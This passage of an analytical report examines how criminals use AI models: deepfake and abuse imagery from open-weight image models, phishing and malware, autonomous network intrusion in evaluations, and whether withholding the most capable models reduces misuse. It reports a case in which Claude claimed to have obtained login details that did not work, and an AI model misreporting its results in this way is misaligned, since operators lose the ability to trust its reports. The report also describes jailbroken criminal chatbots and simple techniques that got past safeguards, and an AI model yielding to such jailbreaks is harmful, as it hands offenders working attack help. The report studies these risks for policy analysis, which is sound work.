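A matrix *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. If *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, training sets only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. This is why a home computer can do the training and the files are easy to share.

An add-on works only with the model family it was made for, because *B* × *A* must have the same dimensions as *W* and its numbers are corrections to the particular values in *W*. An add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator from 2022, generally works with other fine-tunes of version 1.5, because their parameters are still close to the original. It does not work with Flux, a differently designed model from Black Forest Labs. Anyone who switches families needs add-ons made for the new one.

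Switching image models therefore takes more work than switching text models, which a phishing crew can do by editing a few lines of code. Remaking one add-on takes little effort, but a popular model family has thousands of add-ons that a new family lacks at first.

### Deepfake models anyone could download

The largest count of these files is in *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute. They searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for every variant its maker had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. At least 80% of the variants were LoRA add-ons.

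Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the targets were actors or musicians, but more than 1,000 variants in the full collection carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The variants came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had uploaded only one variant, and one had uploaded 975.

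To compare base models, the researchers examined a separate sample of 15,349 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux. They left out rarely downloaded variants and labelled the rest by hand.

| Base-model family | Variants examined | Variants depicting real people | Civitai downloads of those variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,049 |
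| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

About 96% of the model variants depicting real people targeted women. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and within five months its deepfake variants nearly matched Stable Diffusion's in downloads. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai also jumped that August.

Hawkins and colleagues take the jump as a sign that Flux made deepfakes more accessible. But part of the jump may be replacement, since people who switched to Flux had to make new files for the same celebrities. The sample also contains only 1,884 deepfake variants from Civitai, about 5% of the number found under the "Celebrity" tag, so the two families' shares across the whole site may not match those in the sample.

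None of these figures is a count of sexual deepfakes. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and a variant that depicts an actor can have harmless uses. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason not to disclose what their files were for. The study also could not include files that people kept private.

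In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models that recreate real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. That is roughly a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai, although other copies may have gone elsewhere. The ban probably achieved more than taking down an unrestricted text model does, because a text model usually has a near-identical substitute, while an add-on that depicts one person cannot replace one that depicts another.

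### Which models produce abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

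The IWF says open-weight models "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, including some that offenders had trained to depict identified abuse victims. Members of such forums advise each other against hosted services because a company could trace users, and some forums ban people who try to use one. These offenders therefore depend on open-weight models as a group much more than fraudsters do, most of whom seem content with a jailbroken hosted model.

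The rise in videos is harder to interpret. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts also record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they may miss the most realistic ones. But changes in how analysts search are unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase by themselves, and the same page also notes that open-source video models became significantly more available during 2025.

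A few model families dominate open-weight video generation. Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten popular families on Civitai, on an archive of its models and in Reddit communities. They used adult content as a stand-in for sexual deepfakes, which nobody has counted by model. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the models for adult content on Civitai and the archive, and 40% of the search results in adult Reddit communities. It also led in ordinary content on Civitai and the archive, at 41%, so general popularity explains much of its lead in adult content.

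Hosted models matter more for people who don't visit dark-web forums. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok used its image-editing feature on photographs of real people, producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. These users needed no add-on or technical skill. xAI could restrict the feature for all of them at once, but this would hardly affect forum members who were already avoiding Grok.

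Fine-tuning may also become less necessary for committed offenders. The IWF reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from one reference image without further training. Offenders who use them have no collection of add-ons to lose, so they can change base models more easily.

### Stable Diffusion as a test of withholding

Stability AI, the company that funded much of the work on Stable Diffusion, once replaced an open-weight image model with a more restricted one. This change can show what users do when a developer leaves an ability out of the next version.

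The first versions of Stable Diffusion came out between August and October 2022. Their developers had trained them on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images from the web, including a good deal of pornography. Thiel later found many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse imagery in the collection (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). Version 1.5 came with a filter that blocked explicit output, but anyone running the model could switch it off.

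In November 2022, Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* that it had used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the new version's training data. The model's Hugging Face page adds that Stability AI trained it from scratch and set the filter's threshold at 0.1, which excluded even images scored as only slightly likely to be pornographic. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that the company had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography, because a model that can generate both can combine them (Fortune, 2022).

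Users immediately complained that the model drew people badly, because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Within weeks, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a version with a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content.

Most users stayed with version 1 anyway. For each generation, Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants on Civitai tagged for adult content and reported their ratio to other variants. The number of other variants can be calculated from these two figures.

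| Generation | Adult variants | Other variants (approximate) | Adult variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 76,000 | 49 |
| Version 2 | 186 | 930 | 20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 28,000 | 69 |

Kamachee and colleagues present this as evidence that filtering reduces sexual use, but acknowledge that other factors may have contributed. The last two columns suggest that those factors were large. Version 2 had about 99% fewer adult variants than version 1, but it also had about 99% fewer of every other kind. If its users had made adult variants in the same proportion as version 1's users, there would have been about 460 instead of 186. Most of the drop happened because people avoided version 2 for nearly all uses.

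The filter was partly responsible for that rejection because it made the model worse at depicting people. But Stability AI had also changed the component that interprets the user's text. Fortune reports that this change, not the filter, made version 2 worse at imitating celebrities and named artists. Anyone who wanted celebrity deepfakes would therefore have had a reason to avoid version 2 even if its training data had included pornography.

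Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that researchers later got explicit images from version 2 despite its filter. In their own experiments, Creţu and colleagues filtered pictures of children out of the training data and tested whether the resulting models could draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. The best automatic method found only 94% of the children in the data. Even when the filtering was perfect, fine-tuning could add the missing concept, and they conclude that such filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

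That conclusion is compatible with the count of 186 adult variants on Civitai. Creţu and colleagues tested what a determined person could do with a filtered model, whereas the count shows what people chose to do while version 1.5 was free to download. The Decoder reports that Mostaque told critics they could fine-tune adult content back into version 2. Few did, because they already had version 1.5, which didn't need that step.

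### Taking version 1.5 down

The child-safety organisation Thorn reported in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among people dedicated to child sexual abuse two years after its release. Thorn found that they mostly used versions that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography.

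Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original page on Hugging Face around the end of August 2024. Two campaigners, David Evan Harris and David Willner, had been pressing the organisations behind the model. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model. Thorn thinks Runway, which released it, probably did, but nobody has confirmed this. Civitai and GitHub, which also hosted the model, do not appear to have taken similar action.

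A copy of the model was back on Hugging Face by 7 September. In April 2025 its page showed 3.77 million downloads, and that November it showed 2.36 million. These figures count only recent downloads, many of them by software that fetches the model automatically. Still, the model was in heavy use more than a year after the removal, and anyone who had saved it earlier didn't need the copy.

Users moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL because it was a better model that suited them. Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023 without saying how it had treated adult content in the training data. Searches on Civitai for three sexual terms returned more than 300,000 results for SDXL, at least 179,000 for version 1 and 128 for version 2. Makers of celebrity deepfakes later took up Flux within months of its release.

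Abuse offenders appear to have moved to newer models more slowly. When Thorn published its findings in November 2024, SDXL had been available for 16 months and Flux for three. Offenders' existing add-ons and the cost of hardware for larger models may have held them back. No public source shows whether or when most of them left version 1.5.

Version 2 was only a short test of its restrictions, because it was Stability AI's newest main image model for just eight months and users gave up little by staying with its predecessor during that time. If every later open-weight model had come with similar restrictions that were hard to undo, offenders would still be limited to the image quality of 2022. Kamachee and colleagues make a related argument that safeguards can still help once an unsafe model is in circulation. They also describe a newer method of removing sexual content from a finished model,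 which withstood substantial retraining. Developers have seldom tried anything similar, and none of the makers of the ten video models reported testing whether fine-tuning could make their models produce sexual content.

### Whether the first release mattered

The failure of version 2 is weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had released version 1. In April 2022, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, a hosted generator that could also make realistic images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully to make sexual deepfakes of individuals on a large scale. After Stable Diffusion came out that August, hobbyists quickly built adult fine-tunes, simple interfaces and tools for adding a particular person's likeness. They could not have built these for a model that ran only on OpenAI's computers.

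Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures also cover other offences, such as the use of AI to write grooming guides, and companies may have become better at reporting. The timing is consistent with people taking time to build tools around Stable Diffusion, but the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to that model and how much to everything else released in those two years.

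The main objection is that another developer would soon have released a similar model. The training images were public, and so was the research behind Stable Diffusion, much of which came from a university group in Munich. By October 2025 there were at least ten popular families of open-weight video models, so one company withholding its video model would probably have made little difference.

There were fewer candidates to replace Stable Diffusion in 2022. Stability AI had paid for the model's computing power and, together with Hugging Face, had funded the collection of training images. Flux, the first rival to become comparably popular for deepfakes, arrived 22 months after Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without Stable Diffusion, a comparable model would probably have appeared sooner than that, because other developers had less reason to release an open-weight image model while a good one was already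 free. The delay seems likely to have been some months rather than several years.

Filtering the training data before the first release might have been a compromise. Thorn doubts that it would have helped much, since the hobbyists who trained version 1.5 on pornography could have done the same to a cleaner model. That model would have needed more training to produce the same results, and some hobbyists would have given up. If Stability AI and Runway had kept the parameters private, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, hobbyists would have had no model to train until a rival released one.

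## Which crimes a better model helps with

How much a criminal gains from a better base model depends mainly on the task. Some tasks are saturated: an older model already does them about as well as the criminal needs. Writing a believable fake email from a bank is probably one of them. Others are threshold tasks, where models almost always fail below a certain level of ability and often succeed above it. The clearest example is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Criminals can easily switch models if they only need them for saturated tasks, but for a threshold task they may depend entirely on a few of the newest models.

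Thresholds exist partly because some crimes take many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. If a model completes each step with the same probability, *p*, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of taking over the whole network is *p*³².

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing a one-step task | Chance of completing 32 steps |
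|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 99% | 72% |

A fraudster who needs one email would hardly notice if a model's success rate on each step rose from 90% to 98%. For an intruder who must complete 32 steps in a row, the same improvement raises the chance of overall success from 3% to 52%.

Real results fit this formula only roughly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, did so in three of its ten attempts. Under the formula, that implies a success rate of about 96% per step and an average of 18 steps completed. The model averaged 22, perhaps because the harder steps come later. Models can also retry a failed step, so they may not need such high accuracy on each one.

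### Phishing, fraud and simple malware

In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues tested how well criminal AI services and public chatbots wrote malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. Quality varied widely. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were especially good at writing malicious code that compiled and evaded VirusTotal. WolfGPT wrote very readable phishing emails that got past the spam filter OOPSpam. The tools were generally worse at phishing websites, though EscapeGPT produced working ones that went undetected.

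Customers could not judge quality by price. BadGPT cost $120 a month, but its code compiled less often than that of EscapeGPT, which cost about $65. Both services appear to have used GPT-3.5, so the base model doesn't explain the difference. Their jailbreaks and hidden instructions probably mattered more, since even a capable model produces no working code if it refuses or answers evasively.

Compiling is also a low standard. The researchers tested 22 exploits (programs meant to take advantage of a software flaw) that had compiled, and none worked against the two known flaws they were supposed to target. With only 22 attempts, the true success rate could have been as high as 13%, but buyers in 2023 were not getting reliable intrusion tools.

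The AI services' phishing emails were also less convincing than ordinary ones, so a criminal with a decent template would have done better to keep using it. Readers recognised 78% of the AI emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the ordinary ones.

Models improved quickly after that. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people and counted who clicked the link. Emails researched and written entirely by AI got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so each 54% figure could be off by about 20 percentage points. Still, personalised AI emails clearly did much better than generic ones, and the models that wrote them are now more than two years old.

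*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a later trial in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. That is about a dozen people, too few to show whether one chatbot's emails worked better than another's. The rate is also hard to compare with the earlier trial's 54%, because the emails and recipients were different. Neither trial tested whether a 2026 model would get more clicks than a 2024 one, but if a 2024 model already matched human experts, there is probably limited room for improvement in a single email.

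Simple malware is saturated for another reason: criminals can get it without AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on criminal forums and found that unskilled users got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Sellers often give those scripts away once the scripts stop working well. AI could still make malware cheaper. In 2023, the criminal AI services that Lin and colleagues compared charged $5 to $199, while a conventional malware seller charged $399. But a customer could get that saving from an old model as easily as from a new one.

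There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up a criminal's programming. In the closest controlled trial, run in early 2025, ordinary software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools, though they had expected to work faster. Coding tools have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence about criminals in late 2026. Hughes and colleagues found that by mid-2026 forum users saw AI-assisted coding as normal and no longer an advantage.

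Some frauds are more demanding because they happen live. One forum user described answering victims with a cloned voice in real time and, in a few cases, holding video calls with a faked face. A model that works well for written messages may be useless for this, since the victim can immediately notice a delay or a distorted image. Better voice and video models could therefore help these fraudsters even if a better text model would not.

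### Breaking into company networks

AISI's newest test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), shows how suddenly a model can cross a threshold. The test uses a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones, into which the designers had deliberately left a way. For Zero Energy, they reviewed the network's security and planted no such route, so a model had to find weaknesses they did not know about or had not intended.

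GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

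With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate is probably at least 78%, but only under the test's conditions, which were easier than those a criminal would face. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. The newer models might not have succeeded every time without that head start, but the comparison between the models is still informative if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too.

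The difference between the models was smaller on individual tasks. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 difficult challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that a moderate improvement on each part of an attack can make the whole attack possible.

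The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 challenges in AISI's tests without human help, but an intrusion crew can do some of the work itself. A skilled hacker could use the older model for the parts it can manage, do the rest by hand, and perhaps break into the same network over several weeks. GPT-6 Astra would let that hacker work faster and attack more companies at once. Someone without those skills would gain much more from it, because the older model would leave them stuck partway through.

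In either case, the criminal would need to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would get at least one answer 59% of the time. But one answer isn't enough for an intrusion, which may take hundreds of requests. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, so each failed attempt may make the next one harder.

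Because of these safeguards, the version a criminal can reach is less capable than the one AISI tested, though it can still help them. Some offenders might be better off with a weaker model that never refuses.

### What skilled offenders choose

The best-known cases suggest that skilled offenders are willing to use leading hosted models despite the risk of detection. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. That November, the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases.

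The extortionist might have accepted the risk because of the possible income. Stolen Claude accounts are cheap, so losing several would hardly matter to someone demanding hundreds of thousands of dollars. Being identified and arrested, or losing access in the middle of an attack, would matter much more. Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, but by then at least 17 organisations had been victims.

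It is less clear that these offenders needed a leading model. Hughes and colleagues note that the spies mostly used Claude to coordinate ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. They also note that a rebuttal to Anthropic's report suggested a high failure rate. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. A weaker model would probably have made more of these mistakes and needed more supervision, but nobody has repeated the campaign with one.

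OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 also described offenders using AI to speed up familiar methods. The company said it had not seen its models give them new offensive abilities. Google's malware cases involved Gemini's cheaper models, which also suggests that offenders don't always need the strongest model.

Each company sees only its own users, so forum discussions are a useful check. Hughes and colleagues found that users talked about ChatGPT far more than any other AI product, while WormGPT never appeared in more than 25 threads at a time. From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude in large numbers for programming, just as legitimate companies did. Scammers responded to the demand by selling access to Claude that they did not have.

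These forum users knew about jailbroken and unrestricted alternatives, many of them free, and still wanted Claude, which suggests its popularity was not just a result of habit or advertising. Most used it to write ordinary code, such as a website or a bot, that supported an illegal business. Claude has little reason to refuse such requests, so they could use the better model without a jailbreak and with little risk of a ban.

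The newest evidence from victims is more mixed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed a rise in AI-assisted attacks to hacking software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers of API access. The NCSC learns about attacks from the organisations that suffer them, so it can notice attackers whom no AI company would see. It gave no figures for how many attackers used each kind of model.

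### Skills, infrastructure and getting paid

Some researchers doubt that model quality limits crime very much. Hughes and colleagues, all affiliated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, make the most detailed case. From a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, they selected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

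They found a lot of enthusiasm for criminal chatbots but very little evidence that anyone had used them successfully. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future. Users who tried to write malware with AI often had to correct the code, which required already knowing how to program. In one thread, a user explained how to use DeepSeek R1 to hide malware from Windows Defender, and another replied that a threat analyst would be delighted if criminals now worked this way.

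Criminals can already rent malware, stolen access and networks of infected computers from specialists, so an individual offender rarely needs much technical skill. Offenders still have to run servers, manage customers, avoid bans and turn stolen data into money, and a model that writes better code does little to help when a bank freezes suspicious payments.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If a model speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, total output rises by a factor of

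1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose writing takes up a fifth of a fraud crew's time. A model that makes writing five times as fast raises the crew's output by 19%. A better model that makes it ten times as fast raises output by 22%, so switching to the better model adds less than 3%. Even instant writing would raise output by only 25%. The numbers are invented, and the gains hold only if the crew can sell or cash out everything it produces.

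After January 2026, many forum users announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Discussions of phone farms, large collections of real phones that criminals use to get around device checks, also became noticeably more common. If AI had removed the main obstacle to running fake accounts, criminals would have had less need for hundreds of physical phones.

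Competition can reduce the gains further. Romance scammers reported that potential victims had become more suspicious because they saw so much automated content, and that some preferred talking to a chatbot they knew was a chatbot. Some scammers responded by offering more personal attention and charging more for it. Better models may therefore help the first fraudsters who use them, but become much less useful once everyone has them.

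*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a separate study of fraud, supports the same conclusion. It divided discussions on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages of a fraud. Most talk of AI concerned capability, the stage at which criminals acquire tools and skills. The two stages in which they carry out the fraud and extract the money together contained 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. AI was first mentioned in those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

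This is useful evidence about what forum members discuss, but members may have less reason to explain how they take money from victims than to recommend a tool. A fraudster who writes every message with ChatGPT might also stop mentioning it because it has become routine. The study found some sign of this. In the capability stage, where AI was common, posts about it attracted no more replies or interest than other posts, but they did attract more in a stage where AI was rare.

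Hughes and colleagues face a similar problem because they studied forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that closed groups and more serious criminals may behave differently, but argue that major successes would still have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier innovations did. This is reasonable for tools aimed at ordinary offenders, but less so for a small ransomware group that keeps its methods private.

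Forum members' complaints suggest that access to better models still matters to criminals. Since late 2024, members had said that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some turned to older jailbreaks for open-weight models, which never receive updates, but found these models slower, more expensive to run and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make criminal use difficult enough to discourage it on a large scale, even though determined criminals can get around them.

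### Attacks with Artex

Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to 10 July 2026. The most serious challenge to their conclusions came in August, when a Chinese cybersecurity engineer released Artex, an open-source program that uses a language model to automate the stages of an intrusion. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Artex can work with any large language model and that both criminals and state hackers have used it. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

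Artex is a wrapper in a broader sense than the criminal chatbots are, since it gives the model hacking tools and a way to act on the results. Its developer removed the original from GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. Researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet by early November, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some of these may have belonged to lawful security testers, because Artex was designed for testing networks.

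According to the alert, criminals used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The alert also lists a campaign that compromised a service for ConnectWise's cloud backup customers and led to attempts to log in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The FBI did not say how many of those attempts succeeded. Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?* that officials have not connected Artex to a series of outages in the United States that month.

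The FBI says Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. This seems to contradict the forum research, in which novices gained little from AI. One explanation is that chatbot users have to decide what to ask for, whereas Artex has those decisions built in. Hughes and colleagues had described such a product, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person could run, as the most disruptive possibility, but by July they had found almost no trade in anything like it.

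However, the FBI's statement describes what the software makes possible, and the alert does not establish how skilled the attackers were. Experienced criminals may have adopted Artex first because they already had targets and buyers for stolen data. There are no public figures for how much money anyone made with it. The attacks are good evidence that AI can now speed up intrusion, but they don't show whether the difficulty of cashing out still limits financially motivated crime.

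The timing of the increase is also uncertain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the beginning of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Both can be true if attackers had begun using AI for intrusions they would previously have attempted without it. Victims and investigators may also have become better at recognising AI tools once Artex was well known.

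The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, which is its most useful finding for judging how much the base model matters. The agency said the AI agents used tools that typical attackers already had. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, so the Astra models might not have beaten Zero Energy every time if a security team had been watching.

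Better models therefore no longer help much with some intrusions. An attacker looking for any company with an exposed password or an unprotected API can apparently use a cheap open-weight model, try many targets and ignore those that resist. An attacker who wants to enter one particular well-defended company may need a model like GPT-6 Astra, or a team of skilled people. The same attacker's dependence on the newest model could vary greatly from one victim to another.

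The range of crimes that a better model helps with is likely to keep changing. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of them. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in AISI's tests by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has since narrowed on some measures. If open-weight models eventually match the Astra models, networks as secure as Zero Energy may become routine targets too. Until then, most criminals will probably find it easier to attack organisations that neglect basic security. The NCSC said that basic security measures could have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen.

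## Whether withholding the most capable models reduces criminal use

Opponents of restricting AI models often argue that criminals will use the next best one. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the framework used in the debate over open-weight models to judge such claims. They judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. An assessor describes a particular threat, works out how much of it would exist without the model, and checks how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence of extra harm, asks how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. At the time, they found too little research to say how much open-weight models added to several threats, including cyberattacks.

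The same comparison works for a model that its developer withholds. The argument that criminals will substitute another model has four premises:

1. Another model does the job well enough.
2. Criminals can get it.
3. It is as easy to use.
4. It doesn't make them easier to catch.

If all four are true of a crime, withholding the model does not reduce it. If any is false, criminals lose something, although a lower price or more privacy may make up for a slightly weaker model.

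The premises were probably true for most customers when OpenAI retired the Davinci models, since it still sold GPT-3.5. They were probably also true for people who ignored Stable Diffusion 2, since version 1.5 was free to download. In both cases, an alternative at least as good was still available. Withholding the most capable model is a harder test of the argument, because at first no other model is as good. For threshold tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the first premise can be false until a rival developer catches up.

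### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. The model could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything similar. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

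Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in exploiting flaws than in finding them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviews the public evidence and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploitation, but finds its practical advantage in finding flaws unclear. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably did more to stop criminals from turning flaws into attacks than from learning about them.

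The restriction was also never complete. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Criminals could then at least try to jailbreak a model similar to the restricted one.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week later, on 16 June, and anyone could download it. CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores the model on the share of 16 possible milestones it reaches across all the flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

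Ten weeks after Anthropic withheld its model, criminals still had no close equivalent that they could download. The gap in what they could use may have been smaller than the one CAISI measured, because CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to test their full ability and didn't need to do this for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't state a criminal purpose.

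Other developers were also catching up. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% when CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, and its weights were due for release at the end of July.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose training included cyber tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai considered the model capable enough at finding and exploiting flaws to hold back its parameters for two weeks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

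Z.ai then published the parameters under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work. The two weeks gave Z.ai's partners some time to test the model and repair software, but Z.ai could not use what it learned later to improve copies already downloaded.

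### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a direct comparison of the two models on 29 September. Blanco gives the main figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, in 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | 56 (14%) |
| Full control of a program's execution, on 100 tasks from Anthropic's own benchmark | 4% of attempts | 6% of attempts |

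A difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be chance. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so there were probably ten attempts at each. A model may have exploited a few flaws nearly every time and the rest never. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI gave credit for partial progress, so these percentages can't be compared with CAISI's.

Neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at any task in the second test. GLM-5.3 therefore appears to be the first open-weight model past a threshold, though success rates this low are weak evidence of how reliable either model would be in a real attack.

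Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another case, producing an exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40.

Blanco reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's simulated tests, but the same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The tests did not run any code, so they measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether an attack would work.

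Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, but others also found GLM-5.3 to be a large improvement. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

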